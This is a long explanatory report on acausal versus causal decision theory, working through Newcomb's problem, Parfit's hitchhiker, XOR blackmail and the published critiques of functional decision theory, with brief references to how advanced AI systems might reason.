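# Acausal reasoning by consequentialist agents, and when it departs from causal decision theory

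## What acausal decision theories are

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent judges an act by what it would cause. Under an acausal decision theory, the agent also considers outcomes that the act does not cause but that depend on it in another way, for instance because the act is evidence about them. The two kinds of theory recommend the same act in most everyday choices, but they can differ when a fact beyond the agent's influence is correlated with its choice, as when someone has predicted the choice or another agent reasons in the same way. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969, when Robert Nozick published the first and best known of them, Newcomb's problem.

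### Choosing by expected outcomes

Causal and acausal decision theories both describe agents in terms of credences and utilities. Credences are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, so an agent with a credence of 0.7 in rain takes rain to be 70 percent likely. Utilities are numbers that score how good each possible outcome is by the agent's own standards. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In *Expected utility agent*, Yudkowsky and alexei give the example of an act with a 50 percent chance of an outcome worth 20, a 25 percent chance of one worth 35 and a 25 percent chance of one worth 45. Its expected utility is 10 + 8.75 + 11.25, or 30. The agent calculates the expected utility of each option and chooses the option with the highest.

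This report calls an agent that chooses this way a consequentialist, whether or not it accepts the moral doctrine of consequentialism. One example in Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* is a chess program, which has no ethics but searches far ahead and picks moves by the positions it predicts will result. A consequentialist agent may care about its own bank balance, the welfare of strangers or the number of paperclips in existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes its subject as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which values are appropriate.

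The probabilities have to reflect the act under consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail, so they should not study. But studying raises the chance of passing, so the student should have asked how likely they are to pass if they study, and how likely if they do not. Causal and acausal theorists agree about this but disagree about how to interpret the "if".

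### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, thought up the case that shows the disagreement. Nozick learned of it through a mutual friend, Martin David Kruskal of Princeton. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) reports that this happened at a cocktail party. Nozick wrote about the case in his dissertation and then brought it to philosophers' attention in a 1969 paper, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

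An agent faces two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. If it forecast one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box; if it forecast two-boxing, it left that box empty. The agent knows all this. Tossing a coin does not help, since Nozick stipulated that a predictor who foresees a random choice also leaves the box empty. (In his version both boxes were opaque. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that making one of them clear leaves the structure of the case unchanged.)

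| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dominance argument favours taking both boxes. The predictor has already made its prediction, and the million is either in the box or not. If it is there, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either case, and nothing the agent does now can change which case holds. Nozick illustrated this by imagining that the opaque box has a transparent back and that someone has been staring into it for a week. Whatever that person sees, they can also see that the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Gardner printed the example, part of Nozick's comments on readers' letters, in *Reflections on Newcomb's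 problem*, a 1974 column in *Scientific American*.

Many of the letter writers thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that this was too simple. Two-boxers fully expect to find the opaque box empty and go home with $1,000. They take both boxes anyway because they think they would have got nothing if they had left the clear box behind.

The conditional-expectation argument favours taking only the opaque box. Here the agent works out how much it should expect to win given each choice, treating the choice as evidence of what the predictor forecast. Schmidtz and Wright run the numbers for a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time:

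- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff. If it is right with probability p, whichever way the agent chooses, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing one of $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p). The first is larger whenever p exceeds 0.5005, as many of Gardner's correspondents worked out. This calculation assumes that utility is proportional to money, which is harmless here.

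One of the arguments may contain a technical mistake, perhaps because the table above divides up the possibilities in the wrong way. If the columns are instead labelled "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", neither option dominates, because two-boxing pays less in the first column and more in the second. This suggests a rule that dominance reasoning is legitimate only if the probabilities of the columns are the same whichever act the agent chooses. The rule explains the student's mistake and blocks the argument for two-boxing.

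Nozick considered this rule in 1969 and rejected it. He imagined a person who does not know which of two men is his father. One of the men died young of an inherited disease, and the gene responsible also inclines its carriers to scholarship. The person somewhat prefers an academic career to professional baseball. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should choose baseball because becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene. The career choice is evidence about who his father is, but it does not affect that fact. Nozick concluded that probabilities that shift with the act should override dominance only when the act influences the facts in question. In Newcomb's problem, the act does not influence what is in the boxes, so the agent should take both.

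Nozick cautioned that whatever makes one case easy and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who relies on the parallel needs to explain that difference. More than twenty years later, in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Nozick (1991) still found no resolution completely convincing. He tested people's confidence by changing the sum in the first box. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the conditional-expectation argument favours one-boxing as long as that box holds less than $980,000, while the dominance argument favours two-boxing even if it holds only one cent. Nozick thought few people are comfortable following their preferred argument to such extremes.

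### One formula, several kinds of dependence

A single formula covers both arguments and shows where they diverge:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(a → o; x) · u(o)

Here a is an act, x is the situation in which the agent chooses, o ranges over the possible outcomes, and u(o) is the utility of outcome o. P(a → o; x) is the probability that outcome o goes with act a in that situation. The arrow stands for a notion of dependence that the formula does not specify.

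The arrow in this notation originally had a causal meaning. In 1972 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis with a way to reconcile the two arguments. He proposed that an agent use the probabilities of statements such as "if I were to take one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing", rather than the probability of the prediction given the act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978, and their arrow stood for an "if … were" statement of this sort, which tracks causal relations. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses their formula but treats the arrow as a placeholder. Each way of filling it in yields a different decision theory.

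In Newcomb's problem, the two readings of the arrow favor different acts. Let q be the agent's credence that the million is in the opaque box. On a causal reading, the act doesn't affect the contents, so the probability of the million is q for either act. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of $1,000,000 × q, and two-boxing has exactly $1,000 more for every value of q, which is the dominance argument in another form. On an evidential reading, with the 90 percent predictor, the probability of the million is 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, so the expected payoffs are again $900,000 and $101,000. The causal and evidential reasoners can agree about how the predictor works, how reliable it is and what money is worth, and still choose differently.

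To take the acausal stance is to evaluate choices using some notion of how outcomes depend on them other than the causal one. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses what the act is evidence for, and functional decision theory (FDT) uses what would follow if the agent's decision procedure had that output. This definition rules out only causal decision theory (CDT), so two people who both take the stance may disagree about particular cases.

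### Causation and time

An acausal reasoner, despite the name, doesn't deny causation or ignore the effects of its acts. As Nozick observed in 1991, the probability of an outcome given an act already reflects any causal influence the act has on it. An evidential reasoner facing the exam studies because studying helps. Some philosophers do want to keep causation out of decision theory altogether, either because they distrust the concept or, like Richard Jeffrey, because they want a simpler theory. One can take the acausal stance without sharing either motive.

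One-boxers can accept that the predictor acted first and that nothing they do now changes what it did. The other misunderstanding is that they believe their choice causes the box to have been filled. If choices did affect the past, the puzzle would disappear, as Leslie (1991) explains, because taking both boxes would cause the opaque box to be empty. A causal decision theorist would then take one box too. Leslie grants that backward causation would be very odd and sets it aside.

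A writer in the New Statesman (2025), after conversations with the philosopher Huw Price, came to think that quantum mechanics at least permits the present to affect the past, and that the paradox disappears if the present does so. This solution differs from the acausal one because it changes the causal facts of the case but keeps the causal rule for choosing.

Newcomb's own variant of the problem helps distinguish evidential reasoning from belief in backward causation. The predictor writes down a whole number, and the agent wins the million only if that number is prime. The predictor writes a prime only if it forecasts one-boxing. Newcomb seems to have thought this awkward for believers in backward causation, because no choice can make a number prime. Nozick replied on their behalf that the choice would affect which number the predictor wrote, not whether that number was prime. An evidential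 reasoner does not need the choice to affect the number at all, because one-boxing is good evidence that the number is prime.

### The stance applied to consequentialist agents

The 2020 agenda by Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, sets out research on how advanced AI systems might avoid destructive conflict with one another. In Section 7.2, "Acausal reasoning", Clifton takes the acausal stance as a working assumption and considers what it implies for the reasoning of consequentialist agents, which maximise some form of expected utility. Clifton gives four reasons to look beyond causal decision theory.

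1. Many people judge that one-boxing is right in Newcomb's problem, and defenders of acausal theories have replies to the cases in which those theories seem to go wrong.
2. Causation is a difficult concept, and a decision theory that relies on it takes on the difficulties.
3. Several authors have described situations in which others can exploit an agent that follows CDT.
4. According to the evidentialist's wager, an agent that is unsure which theory is correct should lean towards one that counts acausal evidence, because in a large world its choices have far more at stake if such evidence matters.

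One can accept some of these motivations and reject others. Someone who doesn't share the intuition about the boxes could still think that CDT agents are open to exploitation. The wager assumes less than the other motivations, since it requires only some credence that acausal theories are right and a world with enough agents whose choices are correlated with one's own.

Clifton concludes only that the four are sufficient motivation to study what acausal theories imply, not that any such theory is true. The case for studying them depends heavily on how many agents could be involved. If an agent's choice is evidence about the choices of others with whom it has no contact, it may have reason to take into account vastly more agents than it can ever affect. For this reason, Clifton suggests that getting AI systems to handle decision theory correctly could matter even more than giving them the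 correct goals.

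## Three ways an outcome can depend on a choice

The arrow in the expected-utility formula stands for causal dependence in CDT, evidential dependence in EDT and logical dependence in FDT. An outcome depends logically on a choice if it would have been different had the agent's decision procedure given a different output.

### Causal dependence

David Lewis's formula for CDT, from 1981, starts from what the agent does not know about the effects of its acts. A dependency hypothesis, written K, is a full statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. The agent is usually unsure which K is true, so it averages over them:

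U(a) = Σ_K P(K) · u(a, K)

Here u(a, K) is the utility of doing a if K holds. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is full under one dependency hypothesis and empty under another, and the weight the agent gives each hypothesis doesn't depend on which act it is evaluating.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Lewis noticed that the formula works only if the states are dependency hypotheses. If each state is instead a level of utility, such as "things turn out to be worth 10 to me", every act gets the same score, because the states already include whatever the act would achieve.

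Gibbard and Harper's version, which grew out of Stalnaker's letter to Lewis, uses the probabilities of "if … were" statements:

U(a) = Σ_S P(a □→ S) · u(a, S)

The statement a □→ S means that if the agent were to do a, state S would obtain. Stalnaker counted it true if S holds in the possible world most like the actual one among those where the agent does a. Chance events cause a problem for this account. If nobody tosses a coin, there may be no fact about whether it would have landed heads, and then the probabilities in the formula need not add up to one. Lewis's formula, like an earlier one by Brian Skyrms, avoids this problem by including the causal facts in the states. The versions lead to the same choices wherever their background assumptions hold.

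A third version uses Judea Pearl's causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly influences. The operation do(Act = a) sets the act to a and recalculates everything downstream, leaving all other variables unchanged. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use this operation to interpret the causal "if", so that P(a □→ S) becomes P(S | do(Act = a)). In the graph for Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition influences both its act and the prediction. Setting the act with do removes the arrow from the predisposition to the act, so the agent's credence about the prediction doesn't change.

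### Evidential dependence

EDT replaces the agent's credence in K with its credence in K given the act:

V(a) = Σ_K P(K | a) · u(a, K)

Richard Jeffrey developed this approach in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The conditional probability P(K | a) is the probability of K and a together, divided by the probability of a. Gibbard and Harper called V the news value of an act because it measures how much an agent would welcome learning that they had performed the act.

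The two formulas differ only in their weights. Subtracting one from the other gives

V(a) − U(a) = Σ_K [P(K | a) − P(K)] · u(a, K),

which is zero whenever the act is no evidence about how things depend on it. That is the normal situation. Someone who picks up an umbrella learns nothing from doing so about whether umbrellas keep off rain.

EDT needs less information than CDT. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that an agent could in principle estimate V by watching similar agents face the same problem and recording their acts and payoffs. Estimating U requires an experiment in which someone assigns acts to agents at random, and in Newcomb's problem the predictor must not be able to foresee the assignments.

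The ratio that defines P(K | a) has no value if the agent is certain it will not do a. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a defect in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They hold that an EDT agent that is certain it will take $1 rather than $100 cannot consider the $100, and so takes the $1. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disputes this in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He observes that many theorists allow conditional probabilities on events of probability zero, and he sees no reason to rank an undefined value below every number.

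### Logical dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the dependence that matters to FDT with an example about two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that are both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure what is on the other. They say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other in this way, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one. Causal dependence is a special case on this account, since a scribe who copies down a calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different.

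A decision procedure is also a function, which takes beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. A predictor who forecasts the act by modelling the agent has to work out what that function returns, so the agent and the predictor are in the same position as the two calculators. The FDT agent asks which output of its procedure would have the best results, letting everything that depends on that output vary with it.

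The formula applies Pearl's operation to a different variable:

U_FDT(a) = Σ_S P(S | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) · u(a, S)

FDT(P, G, x) stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure, given its credences P, its graph of dependences G and its observations x. The graph has a node for this output, with arrows to the agent's act and to anything else that depends on the same computation. Levinstein and Soares advise an agent to intervene on its algorithm rather than its action, which means setting this node. In Newcomb's problem, the node has arrows to both the act and the prediction, so an FDT agent changes both by setting the output, whereas a CDT agent sets the act and leaves the prediction fixed.

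FDT treats some successful forecasts as independent of the agent's procedure. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99 percent of blue-eyed people take two boxes, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because its eye colour would be the same whatever its procedure returned.

### Newcomb's problem under the three theories

Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever way the agent chooses, and let q again be the agent's credence that the opaque box is full.

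| | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |
| CDT | $1,000,000 × q | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 | Two boxes |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |

Under EDT, the expected value of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and that of two-boxing is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. A CDT agent who foresees that it will two-box sets q, its probability that the opaque box contains $1,000,000, at about 0.01. It then expects about $11,000 from two-boxing and about $10,000 from one-boxing, so it still prefers to two-box.

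FDT gives the same figures as EDT but calculates them differently. If the agent supposes that its procedure returns "one box", the probability of a full box is 0.99. If it supposes that the procedure returns "two boxes", the probability is 0.01. An agent that reasons this way becomes almost certain that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives it no reason to change its mind and take both, because it evaluates two-boxing by supposing that its procedure returns "two boxes". On that supposition, the predictor would have foreseen the choice and the box would probably be empty.

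A CDT agent can also one-box if it is unsure whether it is the real agent or a simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from the possibility that the predictor simulates the agent, which then cannot tell which of the two it is. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box, a gain of $1,000,000. If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs $1,000. With a credence of one half in each, the expected causal gain from one-boxing is $499,500. This differs from FDT in that the agent influences either the prediction or the real choice, but never both.

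Cooper and colleagues ask how far the idea extends to cases without literal simulations. They prove that if the behaviour of predictors and other agents varies smoothly with a CDT agent's own policy, the agent can, with suitable beliefs about where it is, endorse the policy that would have looked best in advance. They also show that when this behaviour changes abruptly, no reasonable way of assigning such beliefs always works. The method therefore removes only some of the disagreement between CDT and its rivals.

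### Updateful and updateless theories

Theories also differ in how they use observations. An updateful agent picks the best act given everything it has seen. An updateless agent picks the policy that would have looked best before it saw anything, then does what that policy prescribes for its situation.

MacDermott and colleagues make the distinction precise with mechanised causal graphs. For each ordinary variable, these graphs add a second variable for the mechanism that determines it. The mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule, which specifies an act for each possible observation. An updateful theory evaluates the decision, conditioning on what the agent has observed, while an updateless theory evaluates the decision rule without conditioning on the observation. Both changes are necessary because an agent that compares rules after conditioning on what it has seen will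 nearly always make the same choices as one that compares acts.

Each of the three kinds of dependence can be combined with either treatment of observations, giving six theories. EDT and CDT, as philosophers normally define them, are updateful. FDT is updateless, and MacDermott and colleagues describe it as updateless CDT with logical causation in place of physical causation.

### Transparent boxes, a hitchhiker and a blackmailer

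EDT and FDT recommend the same choice in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, but they differ in a version where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The agent sees the million in the box.

If the predictor's rule were simply to forecast the agent's act, an agent could resolve to take one box only when the million was missing, making every forecast wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule. The predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to one particular observation, and the agent cannot make that forecast self-defeating.

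CDT recommends taking both boxes, which yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. EDT recommends the same, because the agent can already see the million and its choice is no longer evidence about whether the million is there. FDT recommends taking only the second box. Suppose the predictor is 99 percent accurate and the agent would take both boxes if it found the second one empty. If the agent's policy is to take one box when it sees the million, its expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. If its policy is to take both, its expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000.

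Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy. Once in the city, a CDT agent gains nothing by paying, and for an EDT agent, paying is only evidence of being $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee that they would refuse, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind. An FDT agent would pay, so it can promise honestly and usually gets the lift. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the expected loss is $10,990 for an agent that would pay and $990,000 for one that would refuse.

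Many people think that the hitchhiker should pay but that the agent in front of two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares consider these views inconsistent and suggest that the rescue story has moral overtones that the boxes lack. One could instead conclude that the hitchhiker should pay because of a duty to keep promises, and that the case shows little about rational self-interest.

Yudkowsky and Soares have two further arguments for acting on the earlier policy. First, CDT and EDT agents would themselves commit to one-boxing if someone warned them in time, and it seems wasteful to need a binding commitment to do what one can simply do. Second, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before entering the room with transparent boxes, although information should not make a rational agent expect to do worse. Causal decision theorists claim that their own theory avoids this second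 problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2024 result by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information.

XOR blackmail separates EDT from both of the others. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cause $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these things holds:

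- There are no termites, and the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and the homeowner will not pay.

The homeowner receives the letter, which explains this rule. Given the letter, there are certainly no termites if the homeowner pays, and there certainly are if the homeowner refuses. EDT therefore values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, so the homeowner pays. CDT recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites and refusing saves $1,000.

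FDT also recommends refusing, because it compares policies. Let p be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. A homeowner who would pay gets the letter only when the house has no termites, and so loses $1,000 with probability 1 − p. One who would refuse gets it only when there are termites, and pays nothing. The policy affects when the letter arrives but not the probability of termites, which is p for both homeowners.

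The next table lists the recommended choices under all six theories. Those for the two box problems come from MacDermott and colleagues, and the rest follow from the reasoning above.

| | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Parfit's hitchhiker | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Refuse | Pay |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Refuse | Refuse |
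| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Pay | Refuse |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Pay | Refuse |
| FDT | One box | One box | Pay | Refuse |

The three updateless theories agree on every case here, so updatelessness, not the logical notion of dependence, accounts for FDT's advice about the transparent boxes and the hitchhiker. Outside these cases, updateless CDT differs from the other two when the agent faces a copy of itself. The entries for updateless CDT assume that the agent's decision rule causes the prediction. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the predictor instead relies on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT recommends two-boxing from any standpoint after the birth.

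### Choosing a known loss

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms of it. One is that FDT can recommend an option the agent knows to be worse. Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, with no chance that the situation will recur. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay. FDT recommends refusing, since people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz objects that this is irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed.

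Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence in a similar case of blackmail, where paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. The blackmailer makes the threat only after predicting that the victim will pay. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09 percent of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. The FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the threat and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If such mistakes happened more than 0.1 percent of the time, it would pay.

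In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill turned the complaint into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which holds that an agent that is certain what each of its options would yield should choose the one that yields most. His example, Bomb, has two open boxes. Taking the left box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. Taking the right box costs $100. A long-dead predictor, which errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take the right one. It left a note saying that it had predicted the agent would take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice cannot affect its reputation.

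FDT recommends the left box, even though the agent can see the bomb in it. A policy of going left leads to death only when the predictor errs, while a policy of going right almost always costs $100. Going left therefore has the higher expected utility unless the agent would pay more than $100 trillion trillion to avoid burning to death.

Defenders of FDT reply that one should judge the policy by the probabilities that held before the agent looked. Abram Demski, in a comment on MacAskill's post, argues that a decision problem must specify how agents get into it, and that this procedure determines the probabilities by which to judge them. Nearly all agents who would go left never see a bomb. MacAskill is unconvinced. He argues that someone who used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since discovered that they prefer hummus, should choose hummus whatever their earlier probabilities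 were. Demski answers that the best policy in advance was to choose whichever sandwich one turned out to like, so the updateless agent chooses hummus too. This answers the sandwich example, but the objection still applies to Bomb, where the best policy in advance does require ignoring what one has learned.

Another commenter on the post noticed that the story leaves out what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees an empty left box, FDT gives the ordinary advice to go left when the box is empty and right when it contains a bomb. The objection works only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb.

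Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out paying in Parfit's hitchhiker, since the agent in the city knows exactly what paying and refusing would yield. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay out of self-interest must reject or at least restrict the principle. Violating it is harder to accept in Bomb, mainly because the loss is much larger and the agent can foresee it.

### Whether FDT agents do better

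Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT largely on the grounds that its followers obtain more utility than other agents. Schwarz replies that this depends on which situations are counted. Among people who are already facing blackmail, or already looking at two full boxes, those who follow CDT do better. FDT agents do better only if we also count how seldom they face the blackmail and how often they see the million. An engineer designing an agent for a lifetime of such encounters would count both, but would avoid FDT in a world where people punished its followers.

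Yudkowsky and Soares set such punishments aside as unfair. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, not on how it reaches its decisions. They concede that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. Schwarz adds that a causal decision theorist would call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the outcome also depends on a box's contents, which the agent cannot affect.

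*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) shows that ranking decision theories by average utility requires assumptions, partly because following a theory may affect an agent's utility other than through the act it recommends. If we rule out such effects, and the agents' relevant beliefs are correct, CDT does better than EDT. On a natural reading, however, this also rules out Newcomb's problem, where an agent's way of deciding affects its winnings through the prediction.

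MacAskill and Schwarz both think we can keep FDT's attractions without changing the standard for acts. MacAskill suggests evaluating everything, including characters and dispositions, by its causal effects. It may then be right to become a person who refuses blackmail, even though each refusal is the wrong act. Schwarz would build agents that follow CDT but care about other people, or are proud enough to prefer ruin to submission. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, comes somewhat closer to the critics' view. It presents FDT's advice as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration separate from decision theory.

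These proposals agree with FDT about which dispositions are worth having. They disagree with it only about whether an act can be rational because it comes from a disposition that was worth having, even when the agent now knows it would do better by acting otherwise.

### Which systems compute the same function

MacAskill's other objections concern the dependence relation itself. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two, without modelling the agent's reasoning. It could still be right more often than not, but it does not seem to compute anything like the agent's decision function, so FDT would recommend two-boxing, as in the eye-colour example. MacAskill thinks this undermines the motivation for FDT, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its forecasts.

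Levinstein and Soares sometimes apply a looser standard for dependence. In one of their examples, Death finds its victims by consulting a reliable appointment book. They hold that the entries depend on the victim's decision procedure even if Death knows nothing about how that procedure works. But they offer no general test that distinguishes the appointment book from the predictor who looks at eye colour, and they acknowledge that FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms.

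Without such a test, a small change in a predictor could reverse FDT's advice. MacAskill imagines a physical condition that both inclines people to take one box and leads to money in the box. If the connection is purely physical, FDT recommends two-boxing. If another agent examines the condition, predicts one-boxing and puts the money in, FDT appears to recommend one-boxing. We can vary this agent's intelligence in small steps, and FDT's advice has to switch at one of them. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a defence of CDT, uses a similar sequence. It begins with a lesion that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, then considers a lesion that affects the smoker's decision rule, and ends with Newcomb's problem. It challenges opponents of CDT to identify the step at which they stop agreeing with CDT, and argues that FDT should still agree with CDT when the lesion affects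 the decision rule.

There may also be no fact about which function a system computes. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when a familiar one would not. The two calculators compute the same function if people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, but different functions if they use it in the usual way. The calculators' physical workings don't determine which function they compute, so a predictor's physical workings may not determine whether it is computing the agent's decision function.

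*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a defence published in August 2025, argues that one-boxing must be right if the agent and the predictor subjunctively depend on the same procedure. That is a fair reply to someone who accepts this dependence and still recommends taking both boxes. It does not answer MacAskill's calculator example, which casts doubt on the assumption that they depend on the same procedure.

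### Supposing that a function had a different output

Under FDT, the agent supposes that its decision function returns each act in turn. But a deterministic function returns only one output for a given input, so all but one of these suppositions are mathematically false, just as it is false that 6288 + 1048 equals 3159. Schwarz points out that mathematicians reasoning from a false assumption are willing to derive anything that follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

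An agent could keep the rest of arithmetic fixed to limit what else the supposition changes, but arithmetic entails that the supposition is false. An agent that is certain of both the supposition and the rest of arithmetic therefore has credences that violate the laws of probability. Schwarz also asks whether the function's outputs in other situations change under the supposition. If they can, FDT could recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

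Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an open conjecture were false, and an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor would have responded to a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory general account, and call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could learn logical dependencies from observation.

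An agent can get most of FDT's advice without these suppositions. Schwarz suggests that it could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses a in this situation", an ordinary claim that might have been true. Updateless EDT similarly conditions on the agent's decision rule. It gives the same advice as FDT in every case in the table above, and MacDermott and colleagues consider it probably an adequate substitute, since the two seem to diverge only on problems that philosophers regard as poorly defined. But conditional probabilities do not avoid every difficulty about logic. Demski notes that an EDT agent that is a computer program might prove in advance which act it will choose. It would then have to evaluate the alternatives by conditioning on something it knows to be false.

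## When acausal and causal reasoning recommend different acts

The quantity V(a) − U(a) measures how much an act gains or loses in value when the agent also counts it as evidence. If every available act gained $500 in this way, EDT and CDT would still rank the acts in the same order, so we have to compare the gains of different acts to find out when the theories disagree.

### The condition for disagreement

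Suppose an agent is choosing between a and b, and CDT prefers a. Let C stand for U(a) − U(b), the causal disadvantage of b, and let S(a) stand for V(a) − U(a), the evidential shift of a. The shift depends on how much the agent's credence in each dependency hypothesis would change on learning that it does a. Since V(a) = U(a) + S(a), and likewise for b, subtracting one from the other gives

V(b) − V(a) = [S(b) − S(a)] − C

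EDT therefore prefers b exactly when S(b) − S(a) is greater than C, that is, when the evidence favours the causally worse act by more than that act's causal disadvantage.

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is the causally worse act and C is $1,000. With a 99 percent accurate predictor and a credence of q that the opaque box is full, the shift is (0.99 − q) × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and (0.01 − q) × $1,000,000 for two-boxing. These differ by $980,000 whatever q is, so EDT prefers one-boxing by $979,000. The value of q only determines which act has the shift of larger size. An agent that is nearly sure it will two-box has q close to 0.01, so it would learn almost nothing from two-boxing, and nearly all of the $980,000 comes from the shift for one-boxing, which would surprise it.

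Acausal and causal reasoning recommend different acts only when the act remains correlated with facts it doesn't influence, given everything the agent knows, and this correlation favors the causally worse act by enough to outweigh its causal disadvantage. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem filled the opaque box only when it forecast two-boxing, the correlation would be just as strong and the stakes just as high, but both theories would recommend taking both boxes.

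Knowledge can remove a correlation, as when both boxes are transparent. In the causal graph that MacDermott and colleagues draw for this case, the act is evidence about the payoff through the prediction, and observing the prediction blocks that path. Records of past players might still show that one-boxers leave richer, but the agent already knows what was predicted of it. Introspection can have a similar effect if the agent learns from its inclinations what it would otherwise have learned from its act.

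Knowledge can also create a correlation. In XOR blackmail, the homeowner's willingness to pay becomes evidence about termites only when the letter arrives. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an earlier version in which an artificial agent assigns a 0.4 percent probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a blackmailer's message asks for $100 million. An EDT agent that received the message would pay any sum below $150 million, so it gets the message 99.6 percent of the time.

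### How accurate the predictor must be

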